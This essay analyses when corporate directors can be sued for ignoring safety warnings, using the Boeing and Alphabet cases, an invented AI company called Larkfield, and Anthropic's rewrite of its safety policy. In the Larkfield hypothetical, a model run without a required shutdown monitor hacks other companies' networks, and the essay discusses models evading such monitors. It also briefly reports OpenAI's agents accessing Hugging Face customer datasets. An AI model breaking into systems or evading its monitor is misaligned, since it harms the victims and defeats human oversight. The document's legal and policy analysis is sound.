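On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a 737 MAX at 15,000 feet over Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to repair some rivets, never put the bolts back, and kept no record of removing them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) audited the company and listed 97 alleged instances of noncompliance. Prosecutors concluded that Boeing had breached the agreement that had let it avoid trial over the earlier crashes.

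Boeing shareholders sued again, on the theory that a company's earlier misconduct and reforms should expose its directors to stiffer liability when it fails again. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in ‘Repeat Offender’ Suit* (2026) explained this theory after the hearing. Zurn (2026) dismissed the case, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, on 13 August 2026. Boeing's history did not help the shareholders because the reforms that followed the first suit had changed what the directors did.

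The safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and the full board discussed airplane safety at every meeting. Managers reported on inexperienced workers, defective parts from suppliers, debris left inside aircraft, lost tools and poor records, and explained what they were doing about each problem. In October 2023 the board authorised a $100 million investment in Spirit AeroSystems, the struggling supplier that made the fuselages. The committee met within a day of the door plug blowing out, and some of its members were due to join a factory inspection later that month.

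The shareholders spent 95 pages of their complaint listing board reports they considered red flags. Zurn found that many of these described ordinary business risks. A board that hears its workforce is inexperienced after a pandemic learns that mistakes are more likely, but not that anyone is breaking the law. Other reports were too vague. For example, the directors knew that the FAA had sent the company formal notices, but the shareholders did not allege that the directors knew what the notices were about. Some reports concerned problems unrelated to the missing bolts, such as debris and lost tools.

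The reports on "stamping" came closest to a red flag. Employees are supposed to stamp a record when they finish a manufacturing step, and some were certifying work incorrectly. According to the 2023 report to the board's audit committee, two years of effort had not yet produced meaningful improvement. Zurn still did not consider this a red flag, because managers had investigated the causes, introduced new training and kept working on the problem. She called the warnings in the complaint "yellow flags" at most.

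The reasoning in Zurn's ruling could also protect an AI company's board. Suppose its directors read every quarter that staff sometimes skip a safety test, and that managers are retraining staff and improving the software that tracks testing. If a different safeguard then failed, the ruling would almost certainly protect the directors. It would probably protect them even if the skipped tests contributed to the failure, as long as managers were still making a real effort to fix the problem. The directors would face a greater risk of liability if they read that managers had stopped trying, or that a particular model was about to be released without a test the law required.

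The shareholders also argued that Boeing's production targets were too aggressive to meet safely or legally. Zurn rejected this because the company had repeatedly delayed planned production increases because of defects or regulators' requirements. An AI company accused of always putting speed first could similarly point to launches it had postponed.

### A false safety statement is not the same as failed oversight

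Boeing's shareholders also argued that directors who faced liability in a separate suit in a federal court in Virginia could not fairly decide whether Boeing should sue them in Delaware. In the Virginia suit, shareholders alleged that the directors had misled investors about the company's safety oversight, and the judge let those claims proceed in December 2024.

Zurn disagreed because the federal suit concerned what the directors had said about oversight, whereas the Delaware suit concerned the oversight itself. The federal judge had also not explained in detail why the directors might have acted dishonestly. She contrasted this with an earlier Delaware case about Fitbit, a maker of fitness trackers. A federal court had twice found that investors adequately alleged that the defendants knew Fitbit's product was inaccurate. The Delaware judge in the Fitbit case could rely on those findings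 because the insider-trading claim before him depended on the same knowledge.

This makes it harder to base an oversight claim on a misleading safety framework. A ruling that an AI company's directors may have misled investors about its testing would not establish that they had ignored a warning. The ruling would help the plaintiffs in a Delaware suit much more if the federal judge had found that the directors probably knew about a missing test and the suit was about that same test.

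### The suit against Alphabet's board

Alphabet's directors have faced a derivative suit since November 2026 over claims that they ignored red flags about AI. The suit is mostly about training data and biometrics and has little to do with catastrophic risk. It is only weeks old, and the allegations are untested.

The choice of subjects makes sense after Regions and Facebook. Copyright law already restricts how companies may copy other people's work, and several states restrict the collection of data about faces and voices. Illinois, for example, lets people sue for at least $1,000 when a company collects such data without their consent. A shareholder who complains about these practices can point to laws that predate the company's models and to damages or settlements the company may have to pay.

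If a judge lets the suit proceed, shareholders of other AI companies would learn something about which AI risks a board must monitor and which warnings count as red flags. They would learn less about safety frameworks, because companies must obey copyright and privacy law whatever they have promised about catastrophic risk.

### What a bare framework breach would lack

In both Regions and Facebook, the directors allegedly knew that the company was breaking a binding rule and let it continue. If an AI company breached its safety framework, a shareholder might be able to prove nearly all of the same facts, except that the company broke a binding rule. For example, the board could have received a specific warning from an expert, understood it, and left the problem alone to protect revenue.

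That gap also affects damages. Regions and Facebook lost money largely because regulators penalised them or made them repay customers. If a company breaks only its own policy, no regulator can penalise it for the breach itself, so it may have no losses that a shareholder could recover. For example, a board could knowingly let staff skip a test, and the company could still profit from the model if its release caused no incident.

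A company's breach of a binding rule would not be enough to make its directors liable if they did not know about the breach. Federal prosecutors concluded that Boeing had breached its agreement with them, but the shareholders still lost because the board's papers contained no warning of the breach. A shareholder suing an AI company's directors could therefore lose even if a court found that the company had violated California's SB 53.

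The 2021 Boeing ruling leaves shareholders one possible way to sue when no binding rule applies, which is to show that directors ignored a grave danger. The losses in that case came mainly from the crashes, and the board had no system for hearing about safety and did not respond adequately to the first crash. Leading AI companies already have reporting systems that would defeat the first of these criticisms, so their shareholders would have to show that a disaster occurred and that the board had done almost nothing about a clear earlier warning of it.

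## How would a suit over ignored framework breaches run, from records request to damages?

A shareholder would first ask the company for its board papers. They would then have to show that at least half of the directors could not fairly decide whether to sue. The parties would argue about bad faith, causation and damages only after that. If the papers contain clear warnings about a safeguard that the law required, the suit has a fair chance of surviving a motion to dismiss. It would then probably settle, with insurers paying most of the bill.

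### An invented company

Suppose Larkfield AI, a fictional company, is an ordinary Delaware corporation worth $100 billion, with nine directors and publicly traded shares. It publishes a safety framework under California's SB 53. In the framework, Larkfield promises not to use any model above a certain level of hacking ability, even internally, unless an automatic monitor can shut the model down.

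In January, Larkfield's engineers start using such a model for research without the monitor. In quarterly reports in March and June, the head of safety tells the board that the monitor is missing, that this breaks the framework, and that SB 53 requires the company to follow the framework. Installing the monitor would take three weeks. The minutes record only that the board received each report. In August the model breaks into several other companies' networks. Larkfield compensates them and pays penalties to California.

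### Getting the board's papers

A pension fund that has held $5 million of Larkfield shares for years wants to sue the directors. It knows about the attack but not what the board knew. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute lets shareholders inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. The fund needs only some evidence of wrongdoing, and California's case against Larkfield should be enough.

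The fund could skip this step, but judges notice when shareholders do. In a July 2026 ruling on the student lender MPower Financing, the judge twice noted that the shareholders had not used section 220 before suing, according to Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026).

Delaware narrowed these rights in March 2025, after some judges had ordered inspections almost as extensive as discovery (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands*, 2025). A judge can now normally order only nine kinds of record, including the minutes of board and committee meetings, questionnaires about directors' independence, and materials the board received in connection with actions it took. Directors' emails are not on the list, though a judge can order a substitute for the minutes if the company kept none.

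Because Larkfield's board took no action on the safety reports, the company could argue that the wording leaves them off the list too. The fund would then have to show a "compelling need" for the reports, and clear and convincing evidence that they are necessary and essential to its investigation. It has a decent argument, because the minutes mention the reports but don't show what the directors learned from them. If the board had voted to postpone the monitor, the fund could have obtained the reports more easily.

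Few judges have interpreted the new rules. In *Moran v. UNATION, Inc*, Wright (2025), a magistrate in the Court of Chancery, considered a request from the former chief executive of an events company, who was also its largest outside shareholder. Wright decided that a request is specific enough if the company can understand why the shareholder wants the records and what to look for. But Wright also concluded that the amendments had kept an older rule that shareholders receive only what is essential and sufficient for their purpose. The pension fund should therefore ask for papers about the monitor, not for everything the board has read about safety. Another judge might give the ruling little weight because the events company never properly appeared to argue its side.

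The fund must also make the request in writing and under oath, and prove that it owns shares. McCarter & English's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Strict Enforcement of Section 220 Procedural Requirements* describes a request that a lawyer emailed to the sports-streaming company FloSports for an unnamed "group of investors", without an oath, a power of attorney or proof of ownership. FloSports refused, and the courts upheld the refusal. If Larkfield refuses a valid request, or does not answer within five business days, the fund can ask the Court of Chancery to order the inspection.

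Larkfield can require the fund to agree that any complaint will incorporate all the records the fund receives. A judge could then read the pages that help the directors as well as the ones the fund quotes. If the May minutes recorded a long discussion of the monitor, the fund could not keep them from the judge.

### Counting the directors

The current test for demand futility comes from a case about Facebook, *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2021). A judge considers each director separately and asks whether they gained a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct, whether they face a substantial likelihood of liability, and whether they lack independence from someone who gained such a benefit or faces such liability. A "yes" to any of these questions disqualifies the director. The shareholder must disqualify at least half of the current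 board, which at Larkfield means five of the nine directors (Savitt, McLeod and Reddy, 2021, *Delaware Supreme Court Announces New Demand Futility Test*).

The count covers the directors in office when the fund sues. Suppose two of them joined in October, after the attack.

| Larkfield director | What the fund can allege | Disqualified? |
|---|---|---|
| Founder and chief executive | Chose to run the model without the monitor and received both reports | Yes |
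| Chief operating officer | Received both reports and depends on the founder for a job | Yes |
| Three members of the safety committee | Received both reports, went through them in committee and asked for nothing to change | Probably |
| Two other outside directors | Received both reports among hundreds of pages of board papers | Uncertain |
| Two directors who joined in October | Nothing | No |

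The fund can probably count five directors, but only barely. If one member of the safety committee had pressed management to install the monitor, and the judge was unsure about the other two outside directors, the count would stop at four and the suit would end.

The two uncertain directors might say they never noticed the page about the monitor. That would be careless, but Montgomery-Reeves held that a claim for carelessness does not disqualify a director if the charter exempts directors from paying damages for carelessness. The fund therefore has to persuade the judge that they read and understood the warning. The repetition helps the fund, since a director is less likely to have missed the same warning twice.

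Personal connections may not be enough to show that directors lack independence. The shareholder in the Facebook case wanted to recover more than $88 million that the company had spent on lawyers over a share plan it proposed and then withdrew. The plan would have let Mark Zuckerberg sell most of his stock and keep control. The shareholder argued that most of the board was beholden to Zuckerberg. One director was an early investor and close friend, and another was Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, which bought advertising on Facebook. Neither connection was enough, because the complaint did not show that the friend owed Zuckerberg anything or that the advertising mattered much to Netflix.

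Even if the fund wins the count, Larkfield's board can still hand the case to a special litigation committee made up of the two new directors, who would investigate and could ask the judge to dismiss the suit. Under a 1981 Delaware Supreme Court decision, the judge checks that the committee was independent, acted in good faith and investigated reasonably. The judge may then make their own decision about whether the suit should continue.

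### Which claim to bring

The fund's strongest claim is that Larkfield's directors ignored red flags. Reports to the board identified the missing monitor and the law that required it, and the attack was the kind of event the monitor was meant to stop. This is a much closer match between warning and harm than the Boeing shareholders could show after the door plug blew out. The fund should not claim that the board had no reporting system, because the fund's best evidence came through that system.

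The fund can also bring a Massey claim, because the reports told the directors that Larkfield was breaking the law. Both claims fit these facts. If the minutes also recorded that the directors had discussed the June report and decided to carry on because installing the monitor would delay a product, the fund could no longer say that they had ignored the warning. Its Massey claim would become stronger, though, because they would have decided to keep breaking the law.

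### Did the board's failure cause the loss?

In his Caremark opinion, Allen wrote that a shareholder must prove causation, though he noted that an earlier Delaware Supreme Court decision might instead require directors to disprove it. The timing favours the fund, because the directors learned in March that the monitor was missing and it would have taken three weeks to install. Even an order given in June would have put it in place before August. The directors could also have told the engineers to stop using the model immediately.

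The directors would reply that the monitor might not have stopped the attack. That argument would be strong if the same model had already evaded the monitor in a test, but weak if the monitor had repeatedly caught similar models trying to evade it. Both sides would need expert witnesses, and the outcome might depend on experiments Larkfield ran long before the suit.

### Working out the damages

The fund can recover only Larkfield's losses. A fall in the share price does not count because it is a loss to shareholders, but Larkfield's lost profits might count if the fund could prove them with reasonable certainty.

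The table below uses invented amounts for compensation and legal costs, but the penalty rates are real. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and California's Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500. Suppose Larkfield told 12,000 business customers by email that it never used dangerous models without a monitor. If a judge counted each email as a violation of the Unfair Competition Law, the maximum penalty would be $30 million. At $1,250 per email, the rate the judge chose in the Johnson & Johnson case, the total would be $15 million.

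| Loss | Larkfield pays | Loss after the board knew |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation to the companies attacked | $40 million | $40 million |
| SB 53 penalties for two violations | $2 million | $1 million |
| Unfair Competition Law penalties for 12,000 emails | $15 million | $5 million |
| Lawyers and investigators | $13 million | $13 million |
| Total | $70 million | $59 million |

The last column is smaller because the directors did not cause losses that Larkfield had already incurred. Larkfield sent 8,000 of the emails in February, before the first report, and the other 4,000 in July. It began breaking its framework in January, so it might have owed the $1 million penalty for that even if the board had acted in March. The other SB 53 penalty is for a false statement about compliance that Larkfield published in July.

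These totals could change substantially. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. If a judge treated each of the roughly 200 days the model ran unmonitored as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be about $200 million, though the legislature could have written a daily penalty and did not. The compensation could also be much lower. In the real attack on Hugging Face, the company's own investigation found that OpenAI's agents accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing models or applications, Xinhua reported. After an incident like that, legal fees and penalties might make up most of the loss. Legal costs are also central to the suit against Alphabet's directors, which cites a "tidal wave of litigation" over AI training, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*.

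Larkfield's directors might also ask the judge to subtract from the damages whatever the company gained by running the model without the monitor. It is unclear whether a Delaware judge would agree, since that would let directors use gains from illegal conduct to reduce what they owe.

### Who would pay

In a derivative suit, Delaware lets a company pay the legal fees of directors who acted in good faith, but not a judgment or settlement, because the company would be paying itself. Companies buy insurance to cover those amounts. In a 2021 case about the food company Dole, the Delaware Supreme Court held that the state's public policy does not prevent insurers from covering even a director's fraud. Insurance policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing, but often only after a final judgment has established it.

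Both sides therefore have a strong reason to settle. If the fund wins at trial, the insurers may refuse to pay, and the nine directors are unlikely to have $59 million themselves. Suppose the parties settle for $25 million just before trial and the judge awards the fund's lawyers 20%. Larkfield would receive $20 million, roughly a third of the loss incurred after the board knew, and the directors might pay nothing themselves.

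AI companies may find this insurance harder to buy. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley introduced a clause for directors' policies that excludes almost any claim connected with AI. A developer whose policy contained that clause would have very little cover, and its directors would have more reason to fear a suit like this one.

### Changing one fact at a time

**No report reached the board.** Suppose the founder had removed the page about the monitor before the reports went to the directors. The fund would find no warning in the board papers, and the outside directors could truthfully say they did not know. The suit against them would almost certainly fail, unless the board had never arranged to receive safety reports at all. The founder could still be liable, because Laster held in a 2023 case about McDonald's that officers also have a duty of oversight, which includes reporting red flags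 upward. But the outside directors would have no conflict, so they, rather than the fund, would decide whether Larkfield should sue the founder.

**The board ordered a fix but allowed a long delay.** Suppose the directors had responded to the March report by ordering that the monitor be ready by December. As in the Regions case, much would depend on whether the work needed that long. Even if it did, the fund could ask why nobody stopped using the model in the meantime. The reason for the delay also affects causation, because a monitor that took nine months to build would not have been ready by August, however quickly the board acted.

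**Counsel advised that the wording was ambiguous.** Suppose Larkfield's general counsel had told the board in April that "use" might mean use by customers, so the promise might not cover internal research. Directors who relied on that advice in good faith would probably defeat the claim, even if California later proved the advice wrong and collected its penalty. But advice that a sentence is ambiguous does not necessarily mean that the company is complying. If the general counsel had also recommended installing the monitor to be safe, the advice would look more like another warning. The directors would also have to decide whether to disclose the advice, which would normally be confidential. If they kept it secret, as Regions did, a judge might not assume that it had helped them.

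Suppose the promise appeared only in a voluntary policy that SB 53 did not cover, and Larkfield had said nothing misleading. Without the penalties, the loss after March would fall only from $59 million to $53 million, but the fund's chance of recovering it would fall much further. The fund would have no Massey claim. To show bad faith, it would need reports warning that a serious attack was likely, because a report that the company was breaking its own policy would probably not be enough. The Marriott and SolarWinds rulings would favour the directors, although here Larkfield's own model did the damage.

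If the model had never attacked anyone and California had not sued, the fund might still obtain records, but it would have almost nothing to recover. A judge can award nominal damages for disloyalty, and the fund could ask for changes to how the board monitors safety. Lawyers sometimes earn large fees from suits that produce no payment to the company. Facebook paid more than $68 million to the lawyers whose case led it to withdraw the share plan. But that withdrawal was worth a great deal to other shareholders, and few lawyers would spend years on a suit over a missing monitor whose absence did no harm.

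### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and the for-profit arm of OpenAI are Delaware public benefit corporations, which pursue a stated public benefit as well as profit. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires their directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit stated in the company's charter.

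This duty gives safety limited protection. The public cannot enforce it, because the statute gives outsiders no claim against the directors. A director whose decision is informed and disinterested has met their duties unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" it. Poor balancing does not count as bad faith unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise.

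The MPower ruling was the first to apply this protection to a change of control. MPower urgently needed cash and accepted a loan that could raise two lenders' stake from about 25% to 85%. According to Cooley, Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the shareholders' suit because they challenged only the search for a better financial deal and did not allege that the directors failed to inform themselves about the public benefit or the other people affected. A shareholder suing over AI safety would be less likely to omit that allegation, since the complaint would mainly concern danger to the public.

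The fund's case would be about as strong if Larkfield were a public benefit corporation. The statute protects informed decisions about how to balance interests, but Larkfield's directors made no decision, and the statute does not permit them to break the law. They would be safer if no law required the monitor and they had carefully weighed the danger against the value of the research. The same protection would help a board that was sued by investors after pausing a profitable model for safety reasons.

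A shareholder who sues to enforce the balancing duty must own at least 2% of the company, alone or with others. At a listed company, $2 million of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. Anthropic's investors could reach $2 million with about 24,100 shares at the offering price of $83. OpenAI is not listed, so its shareholders would need the full 2%, which was worth $10 billion at the $500 billion valuation used in its October 2025 share sale.

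The ownership threshold does not apply to every suit against directors, so a shareholder with a small stake in OpenAI would try to present an oversight claim as a case about lawbreaking. OpenAI would argue that the claim was really about how the directors balanced competing interests. The shareholder would win this argument more easily if the company had violated a statute than if it had broken only its own policy.

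Public benefit corporations must also give shareholders a report, at least every two years, with objective facts about whether they are achieving their stated benefit. If a company reported that its safeguards were working after its board had learned that one was missing, the report would be useful evidence against the directors.

### Founders, trustees and private investors

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds a special class of shares that generally lets it choose a majority of the board. In 2025 it appointed Hastings, whose independence the court had considered in the Facebook case.

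A shareholder would find it harder to argue that directors chosen by the Trust are beholden to Anthropic's founders. That would matter most in a case like Fox, where the shareholders disqualified directors because of their ties to Rupert Murdoch. It would matter much less if the directors had personally received and ignored two warnings, because they would face liability regardless of who appointed them.

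Unlike an ordinary shareholder, the Trust could also use its voting power to replace directors who ignored a serious framework breach. The new board could then decide that Anthropic should sue the old one, and nobody would have to prove demand futility. The trustees might prefer to fix the problem without suing, since a lawsuit would be expensive and would publicly expose the company's failures.

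A founder with voting control could instead use the same power to replace directors who wanted to sue. As the Facebook case shows, a founder's control does not by itself disqualify the rest of the board. A shareholder still has to explain why each director would put the founder's interests first.

Delaware also requires a shareholder who brings a derivative suit to have owned shares when the wrong occurred. People who first bought Anthropic shares in the November 2026 offering therefore generally cannot sue over warnings that its directors ignored that summer. Employees and investors who already owned shares then could.

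At a private company, few people can sue, and many of those who can have reasons not to. A large investor may have a partner on the board, and accusing the directors of bad faith could reduce the value of its own stake. Employees who hold only options are not yet shareholders, and their agreements may also limit what they can inspect. In *Keesling v. World Class Health, Inc* (Mitchell, 2026), a company refused a former consultant's records request partly on the ground that his option agreement had waived his inspection rights.

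### Texas and SpaceX

SpaceX became an AI developer in February 2026 when it acquired xAI, a deal discussed in Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX IPO Paperwork Draws Disclosure Scrutiny* (2026). SpaceX had moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so Texas law governs suits against its directors.

In 2025 Texas passed Senate Bill 29, which strengthened the legal presumptions in favour of directors and narrowed shareholders' inspection rights. It also lets companies set a minimum shareholding of up to 3% for bringing a derivative suit, as Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026) explains. SpaceX's bylaws set the minimum at 3%, a stake worth about $37 billion at the company's own $1.25 trillion valuation, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions*. Lowndes' *What SpaceX's Record IPO Means for Shareholder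 Disputes* estimates that the stake was worth roughly $53 billion after the company went public.

Fortune (2026) concluded that probably only Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, would own enough shares to sue. Alphabet, an investor since 2015, might also qualify, but few other shareholders could come close to owning enough.

A federal court has already enforced a threshold like this against a Southwest Airlines shareholder. Jones Day's *Federal Court Upholds Texas's Stock Ownership Threshold for Shareholder Derivative Claims* (2026) recounts that the shareholder, who owned 100 shares, wrote to the board in April 2025 to object to the end of free checked bags. The new law took effect soon afterwards, and the board promptly adopted a 3% threshold. The court dismissed the suit in March 2026. Southwest adopted its threshold after receiving the letter, so other Texas boards may be able to adopt one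 when they expect a suit.

If Larkfield were a Texas company with this rule, the pension fund would need $3 billion of shares instead of $5 million. The directors' conduct might still be bad enough to make them liable, because Texas does not protect directors who knowingly violate the law, and both reports they received stated that Larkfield was violating SB 53. But almost no shareholder could bring the case.

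According to Lowndes, SpaceX's bylaws also ban class actions, send internal disputes to the Texas Business Court or arbitration, and require shareholders to plead their claims in unusual detail. California could still enforce SB 53 against SpaceX's AI business, and the SEC could still sue over a misleading statement about safety. Those suits could cost SpaceX a great deal of money, and its shareholders would have little chance of recovering it from the directors.

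## Can a board avoid exposure by weakening or rewording its framework?

A board can usually avoid exposure by openly withdrawing a promise before the company breaks it. Directors have no general duty to keep a voluntary policy as strict as it was, and loosening it for a considered reason looks like an ordinary business judgment. If they amend the text after a breach, the change helps them only from then on, and the vote may prove that they knew about the breach. Leaving the text in place while ignoring it is riskier still, because the company keeps telling the public something its directors know to be false.

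### Changing the policy in the open

California's SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework but lets the company rewrite it. A large developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute's ban on false statements also covers the justification.

In Delaware, a shareholder who objected to the change would have to show that the directors were conflicted, uninformed or acting in bad faith. That would be hard to prove if the board read the draft, heard the case against it and recorded its reasons. Breaking a voluntary policy is probably not a breach of law, so replacing one probably isn't either.

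Amending a commitment does not reduce the risk it was meant to address. Suppose safety staff warn that attackers can exploit a missing safeguard, and the board responds by deleting the safeguard from the framework. The warning is still in the board's papers, so the directors would need some reason to think the company could do without the safeguard, just as they would if the framework had never mentioned it.

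Timing also affects how a change looks. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which it applies to models that could significantly help a novice make a biological weapon. The standard no longer covered theft by employees who already had access to systems that process a model's weights. Eight days later, Anthropic announced that it was applying ASL-3 to a new model. It looked as though the company had weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. Karnofsky (2026), who works on the policy at Anthropic but was writing for himself, offers a more innocent explanation in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He says that staff had disagreed about what the standard required and that stopping sophisticated insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available.

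A company can also publish a change in a way that few people notice. A 2025 Effective Altruism Forum post, *anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, alleged that Anthropic had dropped a promise about its next level of safeguards and that readers could find the change only in a marked-up comparison of the two versions.

Anthropic has been more open about later changes. The August edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) describes how the policy had changed since the previous report. One change was to the threshold for automated AI research, which METR thought Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed already. Redefining a threshold as a company's models approach it invites suspicion, but disclosing the change at least lets outsiders compare the two definitions.

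### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

The best-known amendment is version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Dario Amodei and the board approved it unanimously, according to *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, Slashdot's summary of a TIME report.

In the March 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic described the policy as "a public commitment" not to train or release potentially catastrophic models until its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied the company would pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. In version 3.0, Anthropic separated its own plans, which it expects to achieve regardless of what competitors do, from its recommendations for the whole industry.

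Anthropic's 2025 framework, for example, required at minimum enough security to stop a foreign government from stealing the weights of a model that could dramatically speed up AI development. Version 3.0 only recommends that level of security for the industry. At the same threshold, Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious security research projects, which are detailed in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. It says the roadmap's goals are not "hard commitments".

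Anthropic's stated reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Futurism.

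Karnofsky had pushed for the change for about a year, and he puts more weight on flaws in the old design. He saw no plausible way, other than a pause of perhaps years, to protect models from government-backed thieves by the time the policy might require it. Declaring a model dangerous enough would have triggered that pause, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable calls. He also writes that he would have wanted a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had expected people to treat loosening it as dishonourable.

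None of these reasons concerns lawsuits. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz asks in passing whether Anthropic made its roadmap goals non-binding to avoid violating SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act, but he offers no evidence that this was the reason.

Anthropic's stated reasons for rewriting its framework would help its directors in a Delaware court. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public benefit purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, and Anthropic defended the rewrite as better for safety as well as for business. A judge might find that argument self-serving and still have no grounds to overrule the board.

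GovAI's researchers disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release models that posed unacceptable risks. They came to prefer it after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. Or it could have kept the promise and used an escape clause in the old policy, which let it lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. The researchers thought this would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They thought it was better for Anthropic to openly back away from the promise than to leave it in place and not keep it, but they worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

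The escape clause would also help Anthropic in court. The old promise was already conditional, so the company gave up less in February than the headlines suggested.

### The people who had relied on the old promise

Much of the criticism was about what Anthropic's staff had said about the old policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out. In an earlier post under the same title, Mowshowitz quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who says Anthropic or its staff used the promise to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to regulate. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it plausible, but could not confirm, that the promise also helped raise money. Drake Thomas,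 an Anthropic employee, conceded that he and many colleagues had presented the commitments as firmer than they proved to be.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic broke promises that mattered, but he thanks it for saying so in advance, which he considers more honest than breaking them silently later.

Most people who trusted the pause promise have little legal recourse. Critics and policymakers did not lose money they could sue to recover. Recruits might have a better claim. In 1996 the California Supreme Court let a man sue his former employer for fraud over false assurances that had persuaded him to move from New York to Los Angeles for the job. Someone who joined Anthropic because of the pause promise would have to show that whoever made it did so without intending to keep it, and explain why they relied on a policy that Anthropic had always said it might revise.

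Investors might argue that Anthropic raised money from them without telling them a rewrite was coming. The company announced a $30 billion funding round on 12 February 2026, twelve days before the rewrite, and by Thomas's account, drafts close to the final version had been circulating among staff for at least three months. Anthropic could answer that nothing was settled, since according to Mowshowitz the board approved the rewrite only "very recently", and that a company does not mislead investors just by considering a change. The investors would also struggle to show that they lost money. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's stock rose so much in the first half of the year that the increase caused an accounting loss of about $80 billion.

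A board is most exposed after it decides to drop a promise and before it announces the change. Once the directors know that the company will not keep the promise, anyone who repeats it to a customer, recruit or investor may be misstating the company's intentions. The board should publish the change quickly and make sure that sales staff and recruiters stop using the old wording in the meantime.

Habryka compared the rewrite to a website that promises never to share its users' private messages, then changes its privacy policy and shares them. The Federal Trade Commission acted in a similar case against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading programme. Gateway had promised not to rent out customers' personal information without their consent. In 2003 it began renting the information to marketers, and only afterwards changed its policy to allow this. The FTC alleged that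 renting the information before the change was deceptive, and that it was unfair to apply the new policy to information collected under the old one. Gateway settled in 2004.

The comparison with Anthropic is imperfect because Gateway's customers had already handed over their information and could not take it back. People who rely on a promise about future AI models are seldom in that position, since a subscriber who dislikes the new policy can cancel. A business customer that signed a long contract because of the old framework would have more reason to complain.

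### Rewriting the framework after a breach

Gateway's experience shows that a new policy does not excuse what a company did under the old one, though amending the policy can still limit the company's exposure.

Larkfield is the invented company whose engineers ran a dangerous model without a promised monitor. If its board had responded to the June report by deleting the promise instead of installing the monitor, Larkfield could still owe penalties for breaking its framework from January to June, and the vote would prove that the directors had read the report. But by the August attack, running the model unmonitored would no longer have broken the framework. A shareholder could not easily blame the main losses on lawbreaking, and would have to argue that the directors had consciously ignored a grave danger.

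The directors would therefore be better off than if they had done nothing, even though the model was no safer. The justification that SB 53 requires might stop them. A company would be reluctant to publish that it had changed a promise because it kept breaking it and did not want to stop, and a more flattering explanation might be false. Larkfield would also have to correct what it had told its customers about monitoring.

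Under the rules of evidence, courts generally do not let plaintiffs use safety improvements made after an accident to prove negligence, partly because companies might otherwise be afraid to make them. A company that weakens its policy does not get this protection, since the change would not have made the accident less likely.

OpenAI may soon face this problem, because it is rewriting its Preparedness Framework after the Hugging Face break-in. If the new version requires OpenAI to monitor every experimental model, California will struggle to use that requirement to prove that the company was careless in July. If the new version exempts experimental models, the state could present the exemption as an attempt to excuse what went wrong.

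A board that amends its framework can defend itself by showing that it recorded its reasons and that the public knew what the company was committed to. Directors who know about a breach but change neither the company's conduct nor the framework lack both defences. They also leave a false statement in public view, which is hard to excuse when correcting it is so easy.

### Does liability make companies promise less?

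If people can sue over a specific promise but not a vague one, lawyers will advise companies to be vague. On this argument, holding companies to their safety promises would lead them to make fewer promises without making the public any safer.

Climate pledges provide some support for this. In June 2024 Canada began requiring companies to back up claims about the environmental benefits of their business using internationally recognised methods, or risk large penalties. The Pathways Alliance, a group of oil-sands producers that had advertised a plan to reach net-zero emissions, removed almost everything from its website. In November 2025 the government proposed repealing parts of the law, saying it had led some companies to slow or reverse their environmental efforts. In New York, the attorney general sued the American arm of JBS, a meat company, over its pledge to reach net zero by 2040. JBS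 settled in 2025 for $1.1 million and agreed to describe net zero as a goal rather than a pledge.

Anthropic makes the same distinction between a goal and a commitment in its roadmap, though no settlement required it to. A company can also become cautious without the threat of a lawsuit. Karnofsky regretted the ambition of the first policy because of how the public reacted to changing it, so Anthropic would probably have dropped its promise to pause even if there were no legal liability.

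Withdrawing a promise is also not always bad. If the Pathways Alliance could not support its claims, readers were better off without them. Readers lose something when a company withdraws a promise it would have kept, but outsiders can rarely tell which promises those were.

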